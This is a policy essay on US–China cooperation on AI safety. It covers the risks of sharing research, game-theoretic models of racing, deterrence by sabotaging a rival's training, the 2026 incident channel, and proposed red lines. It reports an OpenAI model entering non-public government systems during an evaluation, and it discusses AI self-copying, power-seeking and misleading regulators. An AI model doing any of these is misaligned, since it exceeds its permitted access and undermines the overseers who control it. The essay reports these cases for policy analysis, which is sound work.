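Running an evaluation doesn't improve a model, but the techniques testers use to find the most it can do can also help developers build better products. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers now include that instruction in their reasoning models.

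| Area | Advances the global frontier | Differentially advances a rival | Exposes other sensitive information | Provides opportunities for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

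The authors based these ratings on judgement rather than measurement, and none is worse than moderate. The exact topic often matters more than the research area. For example, a joint test of whether models give biased answers reveals nothing about weapons, while a verification device built into a chip might reveal a good deal about the chip.

### Two examples

Suppose the United States and China agree on a form for reporting serious AI incidents. The form specifies what counts as an incident, how severe one must be before a government has to report it, what the report must contain, and who receives it.

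A shared form for reporting AI incidents would not make any model more capable or teach either country a new technique. It contains no secrets, so the two governments could publish it. Completed reports are more sensitive, since an account of how an AI agent broke into a bank might describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet, but the governments can decide in advance which details to leave out. Neither side gets access to the other's models, so there is little opportunity for sabotage. A government could still push for a definition of "incident" that covers more cases at its rival's companies than at its own, or fail to report incidents.

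Suppose rival states develop a joint test of whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. The test could give some volunteers the model and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do on related tasks.

The test would do little to advance the most capable AI systems, although developers can treat a hard test as a target to beat. It could help a rival more directly, because each side would see how the other gets the best performance out of a model. Anyone trying to build a dangerous model could also use a reliable score to track their progress.

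The most serious problem is the content of the test. The experts who write it need to know which steps most beginners fail and what a correct answer looks like, which is close to the knowledge governments want to keep from weapon makers. Their choice of questions may also reveal which threats a government fears and how much its scientists know. An incident form needs only a category such as "biological misuse", without the biological detail the test requires. Joint testing could also give a rival privileged access to the model, and therefore a chance to tamper with it.

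The two countries could share the method, such as how to recruit volunteers and mark their work, without sharing the questions. They could also run one side's model on the other's questions inside a secure computing environment. Bucknall and colleagues point to early trials suggesting that such an environment can keep test data private. But it would make disagreements harder to resolve, since even the allied institutes in the Network's pilot needed each other's code to explain their different scores.

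### Does safety research also make AI more capable?

The main objection to sharing safety research is that much of it also makes AI more capable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind those people prefer. The method made models less likely to give harmful answers, but it also made them better at following instructions, which is a large part of what customers pay for. A country that shared it with a rival would have helped that rival build a better product. Safety research can also make a system reliable enough to use outside the laboratory, in armies as well as hospitals.

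Some states may object to sharing safety research because it can also make models more capable, but one reply is that this overlap varies a lot. A common definition of an AI incident, for example, has almost no effect on what models can do, so the objection is no reason to avoid all cooperation.

One argument for cooperation is that the knowledge spreads anyway. Michael Sellitto, a co-author of Stanford University's AI Index, told Tech Monitor that most academic AI research is intended for open publication, so Chinese researchers could read it even if no American worked with them. This is a good argument about university research but a weaker one about frontier companies, which keep many of their methods secret. Researchers also learn much less from reading a paper than from collaborating on the work.

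Bucknall and colleagues add that if a project would advance dangerous abilities, that may be a reason not to do it at all, even without a partner.

The objection seems strongest for methods of training a model to behave well, which are not among the paper's four areas. The paper describes its list as incomplete, but this is an important omission. If loss of control is a real danger, a method that reliably prevented it might be the most valuable thing one country could give another. The paper does suggest earlier that a state could share a technique that stops AI from copying or improving itself without approval, provided that sharing it revealed no sensitive information. It is still unclear whether anyone could separate such a technique from the rest of a developer's methods.

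### How much do American and Chinese researchers already work together?

American and Chinese researchers have written more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to figures from 2022 that Bucknall and colleagues cite. In AI safety, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American researchers. But a large majority of American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The safety figures exclude 2023 and 2024, for which the data were incomplete.

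The number of joint AI papers is no longer growing rapidly. It roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but rose by only 2.1% in the last year of that period, according to Stanford figures quoted in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). The same study links a fall in the share of machine-learning papers with international co-authors between 2020 and 2024 to fewer joint papers by American and Chinese researchers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI publications and found that collaboration peaked in 2017–2021 and that a "strategic bifurcation" began in 2022.

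Joint American and Chinese research may have held up longer in AI than in other subjects. Joint papers across all sciences fell by 5% in 2021, but ETO, which tracks research on emerging technology, saw no sign of a decline in AI at that time. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* puts the turning point for technology research more broadly in 2019, although the United States is still China's largest research partner.

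More recent figures suggest a slow decline in the share of research that American and Chinese laboratories produce together. In *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, a leading AI conference, Knight counted 141 papers with laboratories from both countries (2.7%), compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0%) in 2024. The analysis relied on an AI coding tool, so it may contain mistakes. It also found that 106 Chinese papers featured Llama, Meta's openly available model, which shows how much can cross the border without a joint project.

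Cutting research ties between China and the United States could make both countries' AI work less influential. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, found that joint papers had more influence than papers either country produced alone. This may partly be because strong teams attract foreign partners more easily.

Unofficial meetings have also continued. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in the site's annual essay contest, describes twelve rounds of talks since 2019 between the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University. Private foundations pay for the talks, which may be why they survived a trade war and two changes of American president. The talks' main product is a glossary of AI terms with parallel American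 and Chinese definitions, last updated in January 2026.

### Legal and security barriers

American researchers may have to check a potential Chinese partner and its institution against sanctions lists, and the research subject against a list of export-controlled goods and software. Companies also face investment rules, and a government committee can review Chinese investments in American firms on security grounds. The two countries renewed their science agreement in December 2024, but it excludes AI and semiconductors, according to Glitchwire, a technology site.

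Bucknall and colleagues complain that few of these checks cover the details of a particular technology. A scientist can use a sanctions list to see whom to avoid, but not to judge whether a joint test would reveal something dangerous.

Fear probably stops some projects that the law would allow. *A half-century of global collaboration in science and the 'Shrinking World'* (2022) found that scientific ties between China and the United States began to weaken in most disciplines around 2019, and suggests that American measures against technology leaks may have had a "chilling effect". Scientific American's *China-U.S. Science Collaborations Are Declining, Slowing Key Research* describes a culture of fear in both countries. Even when a project goes ahead, Western researchers cannot always tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view or the government's.

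### What rivals shared about nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries benefited from preventing accidental or unauthorised explosions on either side, and the early devices were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing how their weapons worked. Later, in the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists developed ways to check that nuclear tests stayed within agreed limits, which helped arms control negotiations.

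The United States was less generous to China. When Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited the Chinese test site, specialists there asked him for the same kind of device. Agnew supported the request but could not persuade the American government, according to Hecker (2026) in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*.

Siegfried Hecker, who was running Los Alamos in 1994, helped start a programme of direct work between American and Chinese weapons laboratories, modelled on one with Russia. Chinese scientists also wanted to work on basic physics and weapon safety, but the State Department limited the programme to the less sensitive subjects of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and safeguarding nuclear material. Joint projects began in 1997, and in June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating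 how to protect and keep track of nuclear material.

The programme ended in 1999, after a congressional committee under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen American warhead designs. An expert panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by spying, but thought it more likely that China had used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also saw potential value in scientific contacts, but Congress and the administration largely ignored that advice.

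Attempts from 2003 onward to restart the work failed because the two sides could not agree on the wording of a letter. China wanted American officials to state that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial, but the officials would agree only to "legal". NTI (2026) reports that experts still meet, most recently in July 2026 at a nuclear security centre outside Beijing, but that rivalry has derailed the official work.

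Hecker believes that the United States lost one of its few views into China's weapons programme, while China carried on without American help. As a founder of the exchange programme, Hecker has an interest in defending it, but the account also contains some evidence for the sceptics. The Chinese institute hosting Hecker's team in October 1994 tested a nuclear device that same week without telling the visitors. Hecker also concludes that the Chinese wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than they wanted particular facts. That kind of knowledge is hard to protect, because visitors can pick it up without seeing any secret documents.

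The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Safety training can make a model more useful, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Governments owned the bombs and could decide alone what to share, but private companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI. The United States was also far ahead of China in nuclear weapons, having carried out 1,054 tests to China's 45 or so. The gap in AI is much narrower, which gives China more to offer but makes American officials more anxious about losing their lead. Sharing is easier in AI in one respect, because scientists publish much that nuclear scientists would have had to keep secret.

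### Does recent experience support the ranking?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, which fits the view that protocols are the easiest place to start. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching announcements from both governments. However, Lim and Kok report that the original proposal concerned incidents that threaten national security, and warnings about such incidents will often contain more sensitive details than Bucknall and colleagues had in mind.

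According to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, American officials also wanted to discuss a harder area, cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. They floated the idea that American and Chinese laboratories should share information. Governments seem to choose topics partly by urgency, so they will not always start with the least risky research.

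The paper leaves the benefits of cooperation to later work, which limits its use as a guide. Protocols are low-risk because they mostly record what people already know, but for the same reason they may add the least to safety. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary has been easy to share, but China Focus finds no mechanism for getting its definitions into American technical standards.

The risk the paper describes can also be a reason to cooperate. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* similarly favours keeping channels open where they show what a rival can do. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials who read it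 a reason to send people who know very little about China's capabilities.

Beijing might also rank the four areas differently. None of the paper's 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, and a government that worries about foreign inspectors may see verification as one of the more dangerous topics. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Ding (2025) is fairly hopeful that the two countries can cooperate while competing, and notes that China co-sponsored a US-led UN resolution on safe AI in 2024.

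The nuclear programme suggests a more basic doubt about ranking research by technical risk. Protecting nuclear material was among the safest topics officials could have chosen, but the work ended when Congress became alarmed about spying on warheads. A low-risk topic makes it easier to start working with a rival but may not protect the work once relations worsen.

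## Why would the United States and China cooperate, and what have they agreed?

The United States and China would both suffer from an AI disaster, but each is reluctant to hold back unless the other does the same. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel. The agreement does not limit what either country may build. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would count as an incident.

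### A race with two possible payoffs

Suppose two countries each choose between racing and restraint, which means slowing down to make their AI safer. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| A country's choice | Payoff if the other restrains | Payoff if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race, when racing alone is fairly safe | 5 | 2 |
| Race, when racing alone is dangerous | 3 | 2 |

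If racing alone is worth 5, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise of restraint doesn't help much, since each side would gain by breaking it.

If the danger cuts the payoff for racing alone to 3, each country does best by matching the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Let p be the chance, in one country's view, that its rival will restrain. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is better when

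4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3.

If a country sees even odds that its rival will show restraint, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so it races. If it sees an 80% chance, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so it holds back. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint can therefore race because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

Friendly words may not give them that confidence. A country that races gets 3 if its rival restrains and only 2 if its rival races too, so even a government that intends to race would like to persuade the other to hold back. Each side therefore has reason to discount the other's assurances. Reducing the harm to a country that restrains while its rival cheats would help more. If that country could notice early and catch up, so that it got 1 instead of 0, the required confidence would fall from two thirds to one half. This is one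 reason why ways to detect cheating matter so much.

### Which game are they playing?

Most of the argument over cooperation is about whether racing alone is better than mutual restraint. Suppose that winning the race safely is worth 6, mutual restraint is worth 4 and a disaster is worth 0. A government that sees a one-in-six chance of disaster values racing alone at 5, and one that sees an even chance values it at 3. Racing alone and mutual restraint are worth the same when the chance of disaster is one in three. Two officials could therefore agree about everything else, including how far to trust the other country, and still disagree about which option is better. Game theory can't resolve that disagreement, because experts disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is.

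Cooperation also requires both governments to see the danger. If Beijing values racing alone at 3 but believes that Washington values it at 5, Beijing should expect Washington to race, and should race too.

Trump's public remarks mostly fit the prisoner's dilemma. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The heads of the AI companies seem torn. Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown that month but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that it is very hard for them to "take aggressive action together" because they value AI for global competition.

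The payoffs above describe a single choice, but real governments choose repeatedly, which can make cooperation worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. A country that breaks a deal gets 5 once and then 2 in every later round, if its rival responds by never cooperating again. A country that keeps the deal gets 4 each time. Keeping it is better as long as each side can see what the other did and the chance of another round after each one is more than one in three. The belief that superintelligence will give its first owner a permanent advantage is harmful partly because a permanent winner need not worry about the next round.

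Trump also has voters to consider. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

### What published models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early mathematical model of a race to build AI. Teams differ in skill, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination of skill and speed builds the AI, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful that team was. Teams take more risks when they strongly dislike the idea of a rival winning, and when cutting corners matters more than skill in deciding who wins. Extra teams can also make the race more dangerous.

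In the model, the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Two teams that know they are nearly tied will both take more risks with safety than they would if they couldn't see each other's progress. More openness between the United States and China is therefore not necessarily good, and its effect probably depends on what they share. A warning about an accident is less likely to speed up a race than news of a breakthrough. But the model assumes a single winner and leaves no room for an agreement, so it doesn't show whether diplomacy would work.

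Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence also supplies reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has good reason to attack before the project is finished. A system that powerful would also be very dangerous if its developer lost control of it. On this view, the people who expect superintelligence to bring the greatest advantage should also be the most worried about racing to build it. The United States and China would then be in something like an assurance game, in which each country does best by holding back if it trusts the other to do the same.

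This is a good argument against anyone who believes that a lead in AI would be decisive but ignores the dangers. It is weaker against people who expect AI to be an important but ordinary technology, where a lead brings more sales and better weapons but doesn't end the contest. They have less reason either to fear a race or to think that everything depends on winning it.

### The deterrence argument

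*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, offers a reason for restraint that does not depend on trust. A state that sees its rival getting close to superintelligence wants to stop the project, because the rival may gain overwhelming power if it keeps control of the system, and everybody is in danger if it loses control.

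A state could respond to a rival's bid for dominance in AI by spying on the project and then quietly sabotaging the model's training. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre or its power supply with cyberweapons, or eventually bomb the data centre. A government that expects this response has less reason to try for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that the great powers are already in this position.

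If racing alone is worth 5 when the project survives and 1 when the rival wrecks it, an even chance of sabotage makes it worth 3 on average. The threat of sabotage would therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, even for a government that thinks AI is easy to control.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American think tank, were sceptical in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). The comparison with nuclear weapons has serious weaknesses. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this kind of deterrence requires a state to strike first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. The state must also be able to tell when to act. A missile launch is easy to see, but a country could get much closer to superintelligence through a better algorithm, which satellites would not detect. Sabotage may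 also delay a project by only a few months, while risking war between two nuclear powers.

Defenders can reply that the largest training projects need huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and that a delay might be enough to persuade a government to negotiate. But a photograph of a data centre does not show what its computers are doing, so a nervous government might strike too early or tolerate a dangerous project. The paper seems more convincing as a description of a danger than as a plan for stability.

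If governments do come to expect sabotage, accidents become more dangerous too. If an AI agent escaped from an American test and damaged a Chinese network, the damage would look a lot like the start of an attack. Washington would need a quick and believable way to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered it.

### From Geneva to Washington

The first official talks on AI between the two governments took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed on them the previous November. American diplomats and security officials raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. The two sides issued separate accounts rather than a joint statement, and the Biden administration left office without holding a second round. In November 2024, however, the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.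 Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits years of unofficial talks with helping to bring about that agreement.

The subject came up again at the leaders' meeting in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety, and that they could talk because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). There is some logic in this, since a country that is ahead can slow down a little without falling behind. But the remark can't have been very reassuring in Beijing, because it implies that the Americans might stop talking if China caught up.

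Relations were tense again by the end of July, when an unnamed source told Axios (*Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*, 2026) that China had adopted measures that created new risks for American firms.

On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. They mainly discussed trade but "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", in the words of Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

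Trade officials have therefore taken over a subject that diplomats and security officials handled in Geneva. This has probably helped, because the trade talks meet often and have political support. But a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt the talks on AI. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, although Trump and Xi have agreed to maintain it.

Few people expected much from the Washington summit. The German Marshall Fund said the day before that earlier talks between the two countries had produced little but frustration, but that new ones might lay a foundation for later coordination. On 24 September, hours before meeting Xi, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" he added (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). Xi said at the summit that the two countries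 had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, which seems at odds with Trump's account of China's position.

### Two texts of one agreement

The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews quotes their passages on AI, which are almost identical and no longer than a short paragraph each.

| | White House | Chinese government |
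|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Limits on building or using AI | None | None |

The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The choice of term could affect what the channel is for. Someone might read "SI incidents" as covering only the most advanced systems, while "AI incidents" could include a fault in a hospital's scheduling software. The White House probably means the same thing by both terms, but using only one would help the two governments recognise an emergency in the same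 way.

Berkowitz notes that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what kind of notice each side would give. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, and China's Foreign Ministry said they would sign a memorandum on it, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship.

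That would be useful, because the leaders' statements change quickly. On 29 September, three days after the texts came out, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead. In the same appearance, he added that the United States already worked with Xi's government "in so many ways" (KSL). The remarks are compatible with an incident channel, which doesn't govern anything, but they suggest Trump did not see the agreement as a step towards shared rules.

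### What Bessent hoped for

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the agreement in a speech in New York on 10 November. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in control. He warned that there should be "no illusions" about their differences.

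Comparing testing practices would go further than the September texts, which mention only an exchange of views. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary did not list testing among the topics, so the comparison may have been an American hope rather than an agreed agenda item. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggested starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, but thought distrust could prevent even that.

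### Did the November exchange happen?

It is not clear that the exchange took place. By 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date for it. If it did happen, the most likely occasion was the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen two days later. The leaders spoke for about an hour, on a crowded agenda that included tariffs, farm exports, Iran and Taiwan.

Trump told NBC afterwards that the two leaders had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". But "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum, he said, as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). His tone had changed since September, when he said the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail. But on the same day, he also said he would not allow strong regulations that sought to control and suppress the technology.

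The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and should keep AI under human control. It presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two leaders. It does not mention guardrails, the AI dialogue or the incident channel, but it does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

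The promised exchange may have been the leaders' conversation, but its only known result is a phrase that one leader used and neither defined. If officials met separately, neither government seems to have announced what they did. The public accounts of Shenzhen contain no list of testing practices or definition of an incident.

EconoTimes found nothing in public documents about who would run the channel or what either side should do after receiving a warning. Bessent and He negotiated the agreement, but a finance ministry is not an obvious choice to assess a report of an escaped AI agent. The American institute that tests models would be better suited, but China's equivalent is a coalition of universities and laboratories, so it would be hard to pair the two directly.

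The United States and China may have secret arrangements, since governments do not usually publish the details of crisis communications. But companies would have to know whom to call, and both governments would need to rehearse. Trump and Xi may return to the subject at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they are due to meet for the fourth time this year (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

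### Chips and supply chains

The United States announced on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, that it would further restrict Chinese access to advanced AI chips from companies such as Nvidia. These restrictions affect what China can build much more directly than the September agreement does. The leaders reported no breakthrough on chips or on China's export controls on rare earths, the metals that many high-technology products need.

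An American official could argue that the chip controls make talks possible, because as long as they preserve a comfortable lead, Washington can give up some of it to work on safety. China's government is more likely to conclude that the United States intends to win and wants China to slow down in the meantime. In the assurance game, that belief lowers p, the perceived chance that the other side will show restraint, and makes racing more attractive. Both arguments seem partly right, so it is hard to say whether lifting the controls would help. It might reassure Beijing, but it would also give Chinese developers more compute to race with.

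The United States is also organising its partners through Pax Silica, a supply-chain group that does not include China. The group gives its members more reliable supplies, whereas the AI dialogue has so far offered only conversation. Judging by where they put their effort, the two governments appear to be preparing mainly for competition.

The dialogue can still be serious. The United States and the Soviet Union competed in almost everything during the Cold War and still found it worthwhile to reduce the chance of an accident. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two governments might begin with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to build mutual trust. But AI may advance too far before those talks are finished.

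### What a hotline can and cannot do

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slow ordinary diplomacy was. According to Lawfare, a site on law and security, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had to hand urgent messages to a telegraph runner and could only pray that the runner would go straight to the Western Union office. The hotline was a teletype link, so leaders exchanged written messages and had a little time to think.

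The hotline between Washington and Moscow worked best when one side needed to explain something that looked threatening. During the Six Day War of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

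When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the Soviet troops in, which Carter did not believe. The hotline let the two leaders communicate, but it could not make Brezhnev tell the truth or withdraw his troops.

China and the United States have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a military one since 2008. According to Lawfare, American officials reportedly used the military line in 2020 to reassure China during a war scare, but the value of hotlines is hard to judge because most of the messages are secret. A hotline also doesn't help if the other side won't answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

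An AI channel would be most useful in a case like that of the *Liberty*. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. If the same thing had happened to a Chinese ministry, Chinese analysts would have seen an intrusion from American computers and might well have suspected American spies. A quick message through the channel could have told them which company's model was responsible, when it got in and what the company was doing to stop it.

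Before that message could be sent, the company would have to notice the intrusion and tell the American government, and officials would have to decide that it was serious enough to report. Beijing would then have to believe them. Noticing the intrusion and reporting it may take the longest. The two governments might have only minutes in a cyber emergency, but the New York and California laws usually give developers days to report a serious incident, and the reports go to state authorities rather than to the officials who handle the line to Beijing.

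Getting the other government to believe a warning is harder. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. It could also mistake a cyberattack for a technical failure if the government that launched it used the channel to blame a runaway model. Technical evidence sent with the warning, such as a record of the agent's actions, would make a false excuse harder to maintain, though a government may hesitate to give its main rival so much detail.

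The two governments could practise warning each other by reporting small accidents. If each reported a few honestly, and the other independently confirmed the details, both would have more reason to believe a warning about a serious accident. They would also have some evidence of whether the other side keeps its word, which matters more in the assurance game than any declaration. But the September texts do not require either government to send such reports, and one that fears embarrassment will be tempted not to report its small accidents.

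## Which red lines have been proposed, and could they work?

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 does not prohibit either country from doing anything. Several groups of scientists and campaigners want governments to go further and agree on red lines. All the main proposals aim to stop AI from helping people make biological weapons, and most would also limit cyberattacks and self-copying. Governments have not agreed on a list of red lines. Models have probably already crossed one of the lines that scientists proposed in 2024.

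### The proposals

The most specific list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first in October 2023. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, participants signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under its five lines, no AI system should:

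- have the ability to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance";
- act to increase its own power and influence "unduly";
- give anyone substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
- have the ability to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- have the ability to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

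The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Kwok-Yan Lam of Singapore's AI safety institute, and the chief executive of Zhipu. According to the organisers' own account, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Chinese officials who heard the proposal the next day were enthusiastic about it. But none of the signatories could commit a government to it.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a meeting in Venice that September, kept the Beijing red lines and added warning levels below them. The new signatories included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic.

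When the group met in Shanghai in July 2025, its members thought some AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' control. *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI, notes that the earlier statements had mostly placed these risks in the future. The group asked for global, verifiable red lines on AI behaviour and an international body to coordinate standards. Hinton, Bengio and Yao signed the statement, as did Fu Ying and Wei Kai, who leads a working group in the industry alliance behind the Chinese companies' safety pledge.

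The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, focused on the use of AI by criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the statement, which covers cyberattacks and biological misuse and treats loss of control as a later danger. The signatories want a legal agreement on how much hacking ability should trigger testing and a delayed release, a capability threshold that is weaker than a ban.

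The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has far more signatories but is less specific. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, two non-profits, launched it at the UN in September 2025. It asks governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Z.ai, which by June 2026 had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. The organisers give ten examples of possible lines but endorse none, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats, which probably made it easier to collect signatures.

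The narrowest proposal came from Dario Amodei, who suggested in a speech to the Security Council in September 2026 starting with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. It was only a suggestion, so nobody has signed it. Xinhua reports that he also wanted common tests for loss of control and ways for states to check that others were keeping their commitments.

| What the line would prevent | IDAIS Beijing, 2024 | IDAIS London, 2026 | Global Call's examples | Amodei, 2026 |
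|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helping to make weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Biological only | Yes | Biological only |
| AI carrying out serious cyberattacks | Yes | Partly, through thresholds | Yes | No |
| AI copying or improving itself without approval | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI misleading its developers or regulators | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI gaining power for itself | Yes | No | No | No |
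| AI that people cannot switch off | No | No | Yes | No |
| AI launching nuclear weapons, or killing without human control | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mass manipulation, posing as a human, harm to children | No | No | Yes | No |

The overlap is less impressive than it looks because many of the same people, including Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Russell and Xue Lan, have backed IDAIS statements as well as the Global Call. The Call's organisers report that the same six worries, including weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control, came up independently at each of their workshops. But people who attend a workshop on red lines probably already favour red lines.

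### Limits on people and limits on machines

Some red lines limit what people do with AI, and others limit what AI systems do by themselves (World Economic Forum, 2025). Amodei's ban is a limit on people, which police and courts know how to enforce because they can investigate what a person did and punish them for it.

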